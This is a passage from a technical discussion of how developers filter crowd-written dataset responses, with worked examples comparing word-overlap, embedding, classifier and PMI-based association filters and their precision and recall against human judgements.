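If ten people write the same rule and a moderator keeps one copy, readers can no longer tell that ten people thought of it. The team removed duplicates partly because participants saw only some of each other's statements, so repetition could be accidental. It was unsure about this choice, since keeping the duplicates would in some ways have represented majority opinion better.

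Participants' votes filtered the statements that remained after moderation. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and kept the statement if the result was at least about 0.723. A statement therefore needed agreement from at least 72% of each group, and from about 85% of each if support was equal. This protects a statement's opponents from being outvoted by a larger group, but it also excludes any rule that only a minority supports.

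Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. Measuring how moderation affected the result would require a third model, trained on principles from the unmoderated statements.

### A language model reads first

A project can have software check every response and send only some to people, which saves reading time. Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025), in *CROSSNEWS-UA*, used this arrangement to build a dataset of 500 pairs of news articles, each with one article in Ukrainian and another in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian or English. Three workers judged whether the people, places, times and events matched, and wrote a short explanation of their answer about the events.

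A majority vote decided the labels. Voting does not work for explanations, because many wordings can be valid, so the language model Command-R checked them. People reviewed responses only when all three workers disagreed or someone appealed a rejection. The project reassigned rejected tasks to workers with strong records.

Dementieva and colleagues report a true positive rate of 96% and a false negative rate of 75% for the model. By the usual definitions, these rates must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong or mislabelled, and readers cannot tell from them how many bad explanations the model missed.

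The other evidence is that workers appealed against fewer than 10% of rejections. The appeal rate depends both on how many rejections were wrong and on how many workers complain. If only wronged workers appeal, a rate of 8% could mean that 8% of rejections were wrong and every wronged worker appealed, or that 40% were wrong and one in five appealed.

Workers on this project had little to gain from an appeal. They earned $0.26 for an accepted task and $0.15 if they were outvoted but their comments were valid. The $0.11 difference is less than four minutes' pay at the project's average speed. The budget lists about $130 in $0.15 payments, or roughly 870 tasks, compared with about 1,250 accepted ones. These counts are rough because the rows of the budget do not add up to its stated total, but they suggest that the project often rejected work from people who had written a sound explanation and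 been outvoted. Some of them may have sincerely disagreed with the majority. Replacing their work would also have raised the agreement in the finished dataset.

Workers rated the project 4.98 out of 5 in a platform survey covering pay, task design and the organisers' responsiveness, so there is no sign of widespread resentment. A low appeal rate is reasonable evidence that few workers felt strongly enough to object, but it provides no evidence about the filter's recall, because nobody appeals when the filter accepts their bad work. To measure both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, reviewers could read a random mix of accepted responses and unappealed rejections without knowing which were which.

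### Cost, fatigue and reviewers who think alike

If two reviewers each read 10,000 responses from 100 workers, at 30 seconds per response, they need 167 hours between them. This costs $2,500 at $15 an hour, the rate that Zhao's team paid its writers. If they disagree on 12% of the responses and discuss each disagreement for two minutes, they need another 80 hours between them. Reading only five responses from each worker would take them about eight hours in total, before any discussion.

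Recruiting better workers can reduce the number of submissions a reviewer has to read. Łajewska and Balog used automatic rules only to flag suspicious highlighting, and the first author checked every submission by hand. In their trial with whole paragraphs, the acceptance rate was 50% for ordinary Mechanical Turk workers and 90% for "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for their record. The average cost per paragraph was $0.36 for ordinary workers and $0.38 for master workers. To collect 100 acceptable submissions, a reviewer would have to read about 200 from ordinary workers but only 111 from master workers.

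Long hours of reading may also make verdicts less consistent. A tired reviewer might start to skim, or judge an answer more strictly after seeing it many times, even though each worker wrote it sincerely. Developers can check for this by putting some earlier responses back into the queue and comparing the two verdicts. Shuffling the queue keeps the verdicts made late in a session from all falling on one worker or question.

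A second reviewer helps less when both have the same outlook. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are bad, that each reviewer rejects 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, and that a response is removed only when both reject it. If their mistakes are independent, they remove 128 bad responses and 2 good ones, which gives a precision of 98%, a recall of 64% and a kappa of 0.56. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they remove 160 bad responses and 40 good ones, so precision falls to 80% even though kappa rises to 1.

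Reviewers can agree because they all miss the same problem. Of the 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, though they may not be typical of all 13,500 contributors. Adding more volunteers from the same community would make the average verdict steadier without making it more representative. For a dataset of opinions, a developer would do better to choose reviewers who are likely to disagree and to have someone outside the group reread a sample of the responses the reviewers unanimously rejected.

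## Filters that compare words

Two reviewers need a combined 167 hours to read 10,000 responses, but software can compare the words in all of them within seconds. A developer builds a filter that does this by choosing a measure of similarity, a text to compare each response with, and a threshold at which the filter acts.

### Measures of similarity

Most of these filters use lexical similarity, which is how far two texts share words, word forms or listed word meanings. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

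Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result ranges from 0 to 1. Developers usually drop common words such as "the" and "you" first. They often reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "barks" and "barking" both count as "bark".

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so it can detect a copy in which somebody has changed a few letters. But three edits can also reverse the meaning of a response, as when "Ask them to bring the dog inside at night" has "inside" changed to "outside".

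The Jaccard index ignores word order. *Comparative analysis of word embeddings in assessing semantic similarity of complex sentences* (Chandrasekaran and Mago, 2020) includes a pair of test sentences in which a sea turtle hunts for fish and a fish hunts for a turtle in the sea. Their content words are identical, so their Jaccard score is 1. Measures based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, can distinguish them. One such measure is ROUGE-L, which developers mostly use to score summaries. If the series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the balanced version of the score is 2L / (m + n). The turtle sentences have four content words each, and the second has them in the reverse order of the first, so L is 1 and the score is 0.25.

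TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight in a text is the number of times it occurs there, multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that 80 of 100 responses mention "dog" and four mention "earplugs". One use of "dog" then has a weight of 0.22, and one use of "earplugs" has a weight of 3.22. To compare two texts, the software takes the cosine of their lists of weights, a and b:

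cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²) )

Two responses that share "earplugs" therefore come out as much more similar than two that share only "dog".

"Call the police" and "Ring the cops" have no content words in common, so word-overlap measures give them a score of 0. The WordNet database can help with such pairs because it groups English words by meaning and links each meaning to broader and narrower ones. A common measure counts the links between two words. Chandrasekaran and Mago point out that this measure treats every link as the same length, which is not always right, and that few other languages have a comparable database.

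Embeddings don't need a hand-made database. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a whole text, and software compares two embeddings with the same cosine formula. The GloVe method calculates word embeddings from counts of how often words occur near each other in a large text collection. Embeddings therefore share features with both word comparison and corpus association, where measures such as pointwise mutual information use these counts directly. Embeddings can connect "cops" with "police", but words with opposite meanings also occur in similar contexts, so "inside" and "outside" tend to have similar embeddings.

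Researchers disagree on whether opposite statements should count as similar. In *Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity*, Solomon, Cohn and colleagues (2021) use the example of "I love pizza" and "I hate pizza". Human annotators rate the pair as dissimilar, while some researchers treat the two sentences as having the same content in a different style. The difference between "love" and "hate" is the information a developer wants from a dataset of opinions.

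### What to compare a response with

The same measure can serve different purposes, depending on what text the responses are compared with and whether the filter removes those that are too similar to it or those that are not similar enough.

| Comparison text | Removing very similar responses catches | Removing very different responses catches |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Copies of the question | Off-topic text and spam, but also short answers |
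| Other responses to the same prompt | Workers who copy each other, but also people who agree | Spam, but also unusual opinions |
| A model answer | Pasted copies of that answer | Wrong answers, but also good ones that the developer did not expect |
| A list of stock phrases | Formulaic text, but also short, correct answers | Anything unlike the listed phrases |

Similar texts from different workers can also suggest that they used a chatbot, and *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) relied on such patterns.

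The invented question about the neighbour's dog has four content words: neighbour, dog, bark and night. The table compares them with the content words of the six responses. The minimum threshold removes responses that score below 0.2, and the maximum threshold removes those that score above 0.8.

| Response | Shared words / all words | Jaccard score | Minimum only | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
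| "Talk to the neighbour and ask them to bring the dog inside at night" | 3/8 | 0.375 | Keep | Keep |
| "Your neighbour's dog barks all night" | 4/4 | 1 | Keep | Remove |
| "good nice good" | 0/6 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| "Wear earplugs" | 0/6 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| "Call the police" | 0/6 | 0 | Remove | Remove |
| "A calm talk with your neighbour may resolve the barking" (from a chatbot) | 2/7 | 0.286 | Keep | Keep |

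If the copied prompt, the spam and the chatbot text are bad and the other three responses are sincere, the minimum threshold has a precision of one in three, because it removes two sincere responses along with the spam. Its recall is also one in three. Adding the maximum threshold catches the copied prompt, which raises precision to two in four and recall to two in three. On its own, the maximum threshold rejects no sincere responses but catches only one of the three bad ones.

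Better thresholds would not solve the remaining problems. The spam and the two short answers all score 0, so any rule based on this score treats them alike. The chatbot text scores 0.286, which is between the scores of the sincere answers. If the developer didn't reduce words to their stems, "barking" would no longer match "barks", and that difference in word endings alone would lower the chatbot text's score to 0.125, below the minimum threshold.

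A minimum threshold also favours people who repeat the question. "If your neighbour's dog barks all night, call the police" scores 0.667, while "Call the police" scores 0, although both express the same opinion. If people who favour calling the police tend to write short answers, the filtered dataset will underrepresent them.

Filters that compare the responses with each other can also remove short answers. "Wear earplugs" shares no content words with the other five responses, so a filter that removes outliers would delete the only suggestion of earplugs. The chatbot text is more likely to pass, because it shares "talk" and "neighbour" with the longest sincere answer.

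### Copies and stock phrases

Maximum thresholds are most useful when a worker can fill the box by rearranging text from the task. Camburu and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *e-SNLI* when they collected explanations for natural language inference from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers had to explain why the label given to each pair of premise (a text) and hypothesis (a statement compared with it) was right. Software in the browser rejected explanations of fewer than three words or symbols and exact copies of the premise or hypothesis.

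Workers could still write an explanation by inserting the two sentences into a template. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists examples, such as the premise followed by "implies" and the hypothesis, or the hypothesis followed by "is a rephrasing of" and the premise. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, the *e-SNLI* team assembled 56 such templates and flagged every explanation that was fewer than ten edits away from one of them. The team had the flagged explanations, 11% of the dataset, annotated again. Wrongly flagging an explanation therefore created extra work but did not leave a gap in the data.

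The team also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations, giving partial credit to those that made only some of the necessary points. The error rate was 9.62% overall, but 19.55% when the hypothesis followed from the premise, compared with 9.38% when it contradicted the premise and 7.26% when it did neither. The rate may be higher for hypotheses that follow from the premise because they often restate part of it, which leaves workers little to add. These rates cover all kinds of errors, so they don't measure the template filter's accuracy, which would require separate grades for flagged and unflagged explanations.

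Formulaic wording is weak evidence of carelessness in this dataset. Camburu and colleagues later observed that the explanations largely follow a set of templates for each label, and called this a natural consequence of the task. The fixed limit of ten edits is also looser for short texts than for long ones. Nine edits might change the punctuation and a word or two in a long sentence, but they could replace most of a response as short as "Wear earplugs".

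Later projects applied further rules to the same crowd-written explanations. *NILE* (2020) dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000. A similar rule for the dog question might remove any response that contains the first sentence of the prompt. It would remove the bare copy, but also the response "If your neighbour's dog barks all night, call the police". *e-ViL* (2021) reused the explanations for a task with images and added a similarity filter, which reduced the share of low-quality explanations by 4.2% in the category that had the most.

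### Checking the form of a text

Some filters hardly look at the words at all. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, describe how they collected restaurant descriptions from crowd workers to train text generators. Workers saw facts about a restaurant, such as its name, price range and customer rating, and turned them into a recommendation. The form accepted only certain characters, stopped workers from submitting the same text several times, and set a minimum length:

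minimum length = characters in the list of facts − 10 × number of facts

The ten characters are roughly the length of each fact's label, such as "priceRange", with its brackets. Dušek and colleagues checked a small, unstated number of trial tasks by hand and report that the rules rejected 100% of the bad submissions. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many good submissions the rules also rejected.

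The length rule does not check whether a text includes the facts. One example in the dataset describes a restaurant called The Wrestlers, with cheap prices and a rating of 1 out of 5. The formula requires about 30 characters for this example. "The Wrestlers is a nice place to go" has 35, so it would pass without mentioning the price or the rating. Dušek and colleagues found that workers tended to leave out facts, particularly when they saw the facts as pictures and a fact was hard to draw.

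The pictures also produced evidence against requiring responses to resemble the prompt. In a preliminary study with 75 sets of facts, some workers saw the facts as text and others saw icons on a map. Those who saw icons wrote descriptions significantly less similar to the original facts, yet human judges rated their descriptions more informative, more natural and better phrased. For a restaurant with cheap food, one worker who read the facts wrote "cheap", while another who saw the picture wrote "low cost". A filter based on shared words would give a higher score to the description that copied the word. The study compared two groups of texts, so it doesn't show that dissimilar descriptions are better in general.

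### Learning which words matter

A developer can train a classifier on examples that people have marked as good or bad, instead of choosing a comparison text and a threshold. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) did this with 15,300 explanations written by Mechanical Turk workers. The workers had read about algorithms used by American government bodies, rated the algorithms from 1 to 5 for qualities such as controversy and harm to society, and explained each rating.

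Two people judged 400 explanations. An explanation was valid if it gave a specific reason for the rating, made sense, and did not just say "it depends". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.80 on another 200, and one of them then judged 1,900 more. The classifier was trained on 2,000 of these 2,500 explanations. Its features were single words, pairs of neighbouring words, the explanation's length, and GloVe similarity to word lists on topics such as money, health, death and emotion.

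On the other 500 explanations, Barnett and Diakopoulos report a precision of 81.9%, a recall of 92.5% and an accuracy of 86.9%. The precision and recall appear to describe the explanations the classifier kept, meaning that about 82% of those were valid and that it kept about 93% of all valid explanations. If so, and given the accuracy, about 93% of the explanations it removed were invalid, and it removed about 82% of all invalid ones. This is a good result for a simple model, and better than the agreement between some human reviewers. But the classifier was trained on what counts as invalid in this task, so it would need new examples for a different one.

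The two ways of counting lead to different filter settings. Barnett and Diakopoulos favoured precision to keep invalid explanations out of their dataset, which means removing more of the doubtful cases. A developer who wanted high precision among removals, to avoid deleting sincere opinions, would tune the same classifier to remove fewer of them.

The classifier kept 10,291 explanations from the full dataset, or 67%. The test results imply that it kept only about 53% of the test explanations, even though these were a random sample with equal numbers from each rating question. Its error rates on the full dataset may therefore differ from those in the test. The explanations it kept also included only about half as many for the middle rating, 3, as for each of the other ratings. Fewer workers may have chosen 3, or the filter may have removed more of their explanations because people in the middle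 may be more likely to write "it depends". If the filter did remove them more often, the remaining workers would look more divided than the original crowd.

### Searching for text worth keeping

A list of phrases can also describe what a developer wants to find. In *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (2023), Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues searched six existing dialogue datasets for messages in which a user reacts to a mistake by the other speaker, who was a chatbot in some datasets and a person in others. They read 1,200 dialogues and collected 67 sentences that signalled a mistake, such as "That's not what I asked you". Software then calculated sentence embeddings for the users' messages in the remaining dialogues and flagged any dialogue with a sentence whose cosine similarity to one of the 67 was at least 0.5. It flagged about a quarter of the dialogues.

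The team then checked samples by hand. It found mistakes in 130 of 555 flagged dialogues (23%) and 58 of 600 unflagged ones (10%). Most of the mistakes came from one dataset of conversations with a chatbot, where 92 of 100 flagged dialogues contained a mistake, as did 46 of 100 unflagged ones. In the other five datasets together, the rates were 8% for flagged dialogues and 2% for unflagged ones. People were blunt with chatbots but tended to correct each other politely, which made mistakes harder to find.

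The search worked badly on a dataset of travel-booking dialogues. It flagged 58.5% of them, but only 8 of the 100 that the team checked contained a mistake. The list of 67 sentences included "I'd really like a 4 star", which resembles many ordinary hotel requests, so the list probably caused some of the false alarms.

Petrak and colleagues estimate the recall of their search at 0.72. This counts all the mistakes in the flagged dialogues, but only 12 of the 58 that the search missed. In the other 46 cases, users ignored the mistake or pointed it out without adding anything useful. Recall falls to 0.35 if all 58 count. The flagged dialogues also included 45 such unhelpful reactions, and leaving these out of both the flagged and the missed cases gives a recall of about 0.64. The 12 useful reactions that the search missed were not represented among the 67 sentences, and a list of spam phrases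 would have the same problem. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) later trained an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, on dialogues with labelled errors. It detected unfamiliar types of error up to 8 percentage points more accurately than the alternatives they tested, including GPT-4o.

### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

In studies that compare these measures with human judgements, people usually rate how similar two texts are, not whether either one should stay in a dataset. The studies therefore test the measures but not the filters that use them. A perfect measure would give "Wear earplugs" and "Call the police" a low similarity score, but both can be sincere answers.

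The table gives correlations with human scores from four studies. Solomon and colleagues collected ratings for about 35,000 sentence pairs, including paraphrases, rewritten reviews and random pairs. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) covers comments on computer code, and *SEFORA* (2026) covers feedback on student essays. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people compare 90 pairs of model-written answers. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share.

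| Study | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | 0.61 (ROUGE-1) | 0.45 (GloVe) |
| *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* | 0.22 (BLEU) | 0.38 |
| *SEFORA* | Below 0.1 (BLEU) | Below 0.3 for common models, 0.67 for the best |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.54 (BLEU), 0.53 (ROUGE-L) | 0.42 for whole answers, 0.61 sentence by sentence |

The studies used different scales and types of correlation, so comparisons within a row are safer than those between rows. Embeddings did better than word overlap on code comments and essay feedback, where two people can easily make the same point in different words. Word overlap did better on the sentence pairs, probably because paraphrases often reuse words and random pairs rarely share any.

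The choice of embedding model can matter as much as the choice between embeddings and word overlap. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of how people describe things, one model matched human votes on the similarity of text descriptions 83.6% of the time and another 66.1%. Most pairs had only one vote, so some of the mismatches may come from the voters. The best result in *SEFORA* depended on adding a phrase before each comment that identified it as feedback on a student's paragraph. Even then, *SEFORA* describes the scores as too unreliable for evaluation.

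Results also depend on who supplies the ratings. Solomon and colleagues separated annotators who mostly gave scores of 1 or 5 from those who mostly gave 2 or 4. ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.70 with the first group's scores and at 0.28 with the second group's. Removing unreliable annotators raised the second correlation to 0.45.

Embeddings of whole answers mainly reflect their topic, which answers to the same prompt share. One pair in the study by Qiu and colleagues had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but human annotators rated it only 2 out of 5. In a larger comparison of 18 language models, answers to the same prompt from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.82, against about 0.1 for random pairs, which mostly came from different prompts. The corresponding ROUGE-L scores were 0.18 and 0.09. Embeddings should therefore be much better than word overlap at finding off-topic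 responses, but less useful for distinguishing between on-topic responses. These were long, model-written answers, and a two-word response such as "Wear earplugs" contains much less information for an embedding to capture.

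## Filters that use word association in large text collections

Two words or texts have a corpus association if they occur together in a large text collection more often than chance predicts. A filter based on corpus association keeps a response if its words are associated with the prompt's words. Such a filter might keep "Wear earplugs" as a response to the question about the barking dog, even though the two share no content words, because people who write about noisy dogs sometimes mention earplugs.

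In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks (1990) proposed measuring word association by counting words in text. Psychologists had previously measured it by asking people. In an influential early study that Church and Hanks describe, a few thousand people wrote down a word in response to each of 200 others, and their most common response to "doctor" was "nurse".

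### Scores from word counts

The software splits the collection into windows, such as passages of a few sentences, and counts how many contain each word and how many contain both. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the share of windows with both words to the share that chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles how often they occur together relative to chance. The formula above ignores word order, but Mohammad and Hirst explain that Church and Hanks's original version counts only cases where x comes before y, so swapping the words can change the score.

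PMI has no fixed maximum, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Bouma (2009), in *Normalized (Pointwise) Mutual Information in Collocation Extraction*, divides PMI by −log₂ p(x, y). The result ranges from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that never occur apart. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2007), in *The Google Similarity Distance*, use the number of web pages that a search engine finds for each word. With f for the number of pages or windows and N for the total, their normalised Google distance is

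NGD(x, y) = ( max(log f(x), log f(y)) − log f(x, y) ) / ( log N − min(log f(x), log f(y)) )

A lower distance means a closer association. The distance is 0 for words that always occur together and 1 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts.

The table applies all three measures to an invented collection of 1,000,000 windows, 2,000 of which contain "bark".

| Word | Windows with the word | Windows shared with "bark" | Shared windows expected by chance | PMI | Normalised PMI | Google distance |
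|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earplug | 500 | 20 | 1 | 4.32 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| good | 50,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| police | 4,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bark | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 8.97 | 1 | 0 |

"Earplug" shares 20 windows with "bark", compared with one expected by chance, so the pair's PMI is log₂ 20, or 4.32. A filter that required a PMI of at least 1 would keep "Wear earplugs" and remove "good nice good", which both had a word-overlap score of 0. But it would also remove "Call the police", because "police" appears in so many other contexts in this collection that it is no more common near "bark" than elsewhere.

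The last row shows the scores when a worker copies the prompt. A copied word such as "bark" gets the best possible score on all three measures, because it appears in every window that contains the prompt word. Ignoring identical words would not solve this, because "dog" in the copy is still strongly associated with "bark" in the prompt. An association filter therefore needs a separate check for copying.

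The developer also has to combine the word scores into one score for the response. If "wear" has a PMI of 0 with "bark", the average for "Wear earplugs" is 2.16. Averaging lowers the scores of long answers that contain many ordinary words, while taking the highest score would let spam such as "good nice earplugs" pass because of one relevant word. Using more of the prompt's words can help, but not always for the right reason. "Police" may be associated with "neighbour" and "night" because of crime reports, in which case the filter would keep "Call the police" for a reason unrelated to dogs.

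Very common words need separate treatment. The Wikipedia article *Pointwise mutual information* gives a PMI of −3.71 for "of" and "and", which occur together 1,190 times in the text it uses. The score is negative because both words are so frequent that they would be expected to occur together far more often by chance. Developers can drop such words, as they do before measuring word overlap.

### Rare words

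Suppose that the misspelling "earpulg" occurs in only one of the million windows, and that this window happens to contain "bark". By chance, the expected number of shared windows is 0.002, so the PMI is log₂ 500, or 8.97. This equals the score for a copied word and is more than twice the score for "earplug", which is based on 20 shared windows. The misspelling still scores as more closely associated with "bark" than the correct spelling does on normalised PMI (0.45 against 0.28) and on Google distance (0.55 against 0.61, where lower means closer). If the one window had not contained "bark", the PMI would have been minus infinity.

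Even a word as common as "earplug" can get an unstable score. An unrelated word that occurs in 500 windows will share one of them with "bark" on average. But if the number varies at random around that average, the word will share none about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. With two or more, its PMI is at least 1, so the filter would treat it as relevant. Requiring at least five shared windows reduces the chance of this error to about 0.4%. However, rare words can then hardly ever count in a response's favour, and an unusual but useful suggestion is quite likely to contain one.

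### Tests on common-sense statements

Researchers have compared the results of similar filters with human judgments of common-sense statements, many written by volunteers. These statements are more like crowd workers' responses than preference labels are, but they are short claims about the world rather than answers or opinions.

*Automatic Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge for Refining Japanese ConceptNet* (Shudo, Rzepka and Araki, 2016) tested two filters on ConceptNet, a database that combines volunteers' contributions with dictionaries and other sources. Each entry links two concepts by a relation, such as butter being made of milk. The looser filter accepted an entry if at least one sentence in a large collection of Japanese blogs contained both concepts. The stricter filter also required the sentence to contain a word for the relation, such as a form of "make" or a synonym, or, for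 locations, a particle meaning roughly "in" or "at". Neither filter calculated PMI, so a pair of common words could pass by chance.

Shudo and colleagues drew 100 entries at random for each of three relations. Ten annotators rated how commonsensical each entry was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the team counted ratings in the more commonsensical half of the scale as correct. The team reports precision for the entries that the filter accepted. The table adds counts for the rejected entries, calculated from the published rates.

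| Relation and filter | Accepted entries that were good | Rejected entries that were bad | Share of all bad entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of, stricter | 32 of 41 (78%) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 59% |
| Made of, looser | 57 of 72 (79%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 32% |
| Used for, stricter | 33 of 33 (100%) | 20 of 67 (30%) | 100% |
| Used for, looser | 53 of 61 (87%) | 12 of 39 (31%) | 60% |
| Location, stricter | 16 of 26 (62%) | 34 of 74 (46%) | 77% |
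| Location, looser | 39 of 67 (58%) | 16 of 33 (48%) | 36% |

For "made of", 78% of the entries were good to begin with, so the stricter filter's 78% precision is no better than accepting entries at random. It did much better for "used for", where it accepted 33 of the 100 entries and avoided all 20 bad ones. Random selection of 33 entries would do that less than once in 3,000 attempts. But the filter also rejected 47 good entries. Across all three relations, it rejected 200 entries, of which only 67 were bad. Its precision at removing bad entries was therefore 34%, against 29% for removing entries at random.

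Some false rejections came from wording. The blogs contained 11 sentences that linked "lamp" with glass and "make", but none that did so for "lighting equipment". Shudo and colleagues also found that some contributors had tried to be original, and that annotators accepted several of their unusual entries, including one that described prejudice as being made of a lack of information. False acceptances often came from sentences that related the words in a different way. The filter accepted the claim that fermented soybeans are made of tofu because a blogger who loved both planned to make them.

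The annotators gave identical ratings to only three of the 300 entries, though ten people using a ten-point scale will rarely all agree. When Shudo and colleagues dropped the entries with doubtful ratings, the stricter filter's precision for "made of" rose to 87%. Most of this rise came from the change in the test set, since 84% of the remaining entries were good.

People's ratings of such statements also depend on how researchers ask for them. Gordon, Van Durme and Schubert (2010), in *Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge with Mechanical Turk*, had crowd workers rate statements that software had extracted from text. After the team simplified the question and reversed the order of the answers, the average correlation between workers' ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.47. A researcher's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers'. Some workers had probably read the scale backwards, because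 their ratings had a strong negative correlation with everyone else's.

### Association estimated by a language model

Counting only works for words that occur often enough in the collection. A language model can estimate the probability of a phrase it has never seen, so it can estimate the association between two phrases that have never occurred together. The estimate uses PMI in the form log p(y | x) − log p(y), which measures how much more probable y becomes once x is known.

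*Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* (Feldman, Davison and Rush, 2019) used BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. The software turns an entry into a sentence, such as "You are likely to find a ferret in the pet store". It hides "pet store" and has BERT estimate the probability of those words. Then it hides "ferret" as well and repeats the estimate. If "pet store" is much more probable when "ferret" is visible, the two are associated. The software also does this in the other direction, hiding "ferret" first, and averages the results. Most versions of the method give extra weight to the estimate made while the other part is visible.

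In a test with 2,400 entries, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.8%. That score is possible with any precision from 65% upwards. Accepting every entry would have scored 66.7%, because half were valid, and the best model trained on ConceptNet itself reached 89.2%. The valid entries came from volunteers, and the invalid ones were valid entries with one part replaced at random. The test therefore measured how well the method detects mismatched text, which is probably easier than detecting careless text by someone who has read the question.

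Feldman and colleagues also scored 3,000 candidate statements drawn from Wikipedia, and two people rated the 100 with the highest scores. The average rating was 3.00 out of 4, where 3 meant "sometimes true", compared with 2.61 for the best trained model. This slightly overstates the method's performance, because the team chose one of its settings by comparing ratings of its top 100. Agreement between the raters was also low, with a kappa of 0.23. The larger limitation for filtering is that they rated only the top of the list, so the test doesn't measure how many good statements a filter would have removed from the bottom.

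A relevance check in *UNcommonsense Reasoning* applies a related idea to text that crowd workers wrote. Each explanation z had to connect a context x with an unlikely outcome y, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-2 to test whether

p(y | x, z) − p(y | z) > ε

where ε is a threshold. Their description gives neither the value of ε nor the number of explanations that failed. The check compares the same two probabilities that PMI would, but subtracts one from the other instead of taking the logarithm of their ratio.

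The formula has a weakness as a spam filter. The explanation appears in both terms, so the difference measures how much the context helps GPT-2 predict the outcome. In the example about Cameron, the context and the outcome both mention sushi. Suppose the explanation is "good nice good", and GPT-2 gives the word "sushi" in the outcome a probability of 0.20 with the context and 0.001 without it. The difference is 0.199. A real explanation that mentions sushi might give 0.25 with the context and 0.15 without it, a difference of 0.10. The spam would score higher, at least on this word. Comparing p(y | x, z) with p(y | x) would instead measure how much the explanation helps, and useless text would score close to 0. Zhao's team also checked for contradictions with GPT-3 and read samples by hand.

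PMI also underlies a current measure for selecting training data, instruction-following difficulty. One version divides the perplexity of a response y given the prompt x by its perplexity without the prompt. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is p(y)^(−1/n). Therefore

ppl(y | x) / ppl(y) = ( p(y | x) / p(y) )^(−1/n) = exp( −PMI(x; y) / n )

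with PMI in natural logarithms. A ratio below 1 means that the prompt makes the response more probable. A ratio above 1 means negative association, so the model finds the response less likely after the prompt than on its own, as might happen with an answer pasted into the wrong box.

The ratio depends on the length of the response. If the prompt makes a response 20 times as probable, the PMI is ln 20, or 3.00, and the ratio is 0.37 for a response of three tokens but 0.90 for one of 30. Developers who select data by this ratio usually discard examples with values above 1 and prefer those just below it, because they want examples that are still difficult for the model. A relevance filter would treat a value just below 1 as a weak association and might remove the same examples.

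### What people write about and what they think

The main objection to these filters is that text collections record what people write about, which can differ from what usually happens and from what people think is right. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the first difference reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, but plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

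Gordon and Van Durme partly attribute this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as they need to and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, because the listener already assumes it. They also write more about what they find interesting or important. An obvious answer may therefore have a weak association with the prompt, because people rarely think it worth writing down.

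PMI corrects for how common each word is, but not for why people write about two things together. Gordon and Van Durme describe a system that extracted general statements from text and used PMI to help decide whether each applied to all, most or some members of a group. The system had to override PMI for body parts, since people rarely write that someone has a spleen. In an evaluation of 480 statements from the same project, those found at least twice were better than those found once, but further repetition made little difference.

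The second difference, between what people mention and what they approve of, is more serious for a dataset of opinions. Articles that warn owners not to feed chocolate to dogs strengthen the association between "dog" and "chocolate". An association filter would therefore probably keep the dangerous advice "Give the dog some chocolate to calm it down". Figures of speech have a similar effect. Gordon notes in his dissertation, *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, that the phrase "when pigs fly" led the extraction system to produce the claim that pigs may fly.

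The filter will tend to remove sincere answers that people seldom write about, even if many people would agree with them. Gordon and colleagues draw a related contrast between the facts that volunteers contribute "off the tops of their heads" and the subjects that people normally write about. Filtering a crowd's answers by their resemblance to published text could remove some of the answers that made the crowd worth asking.

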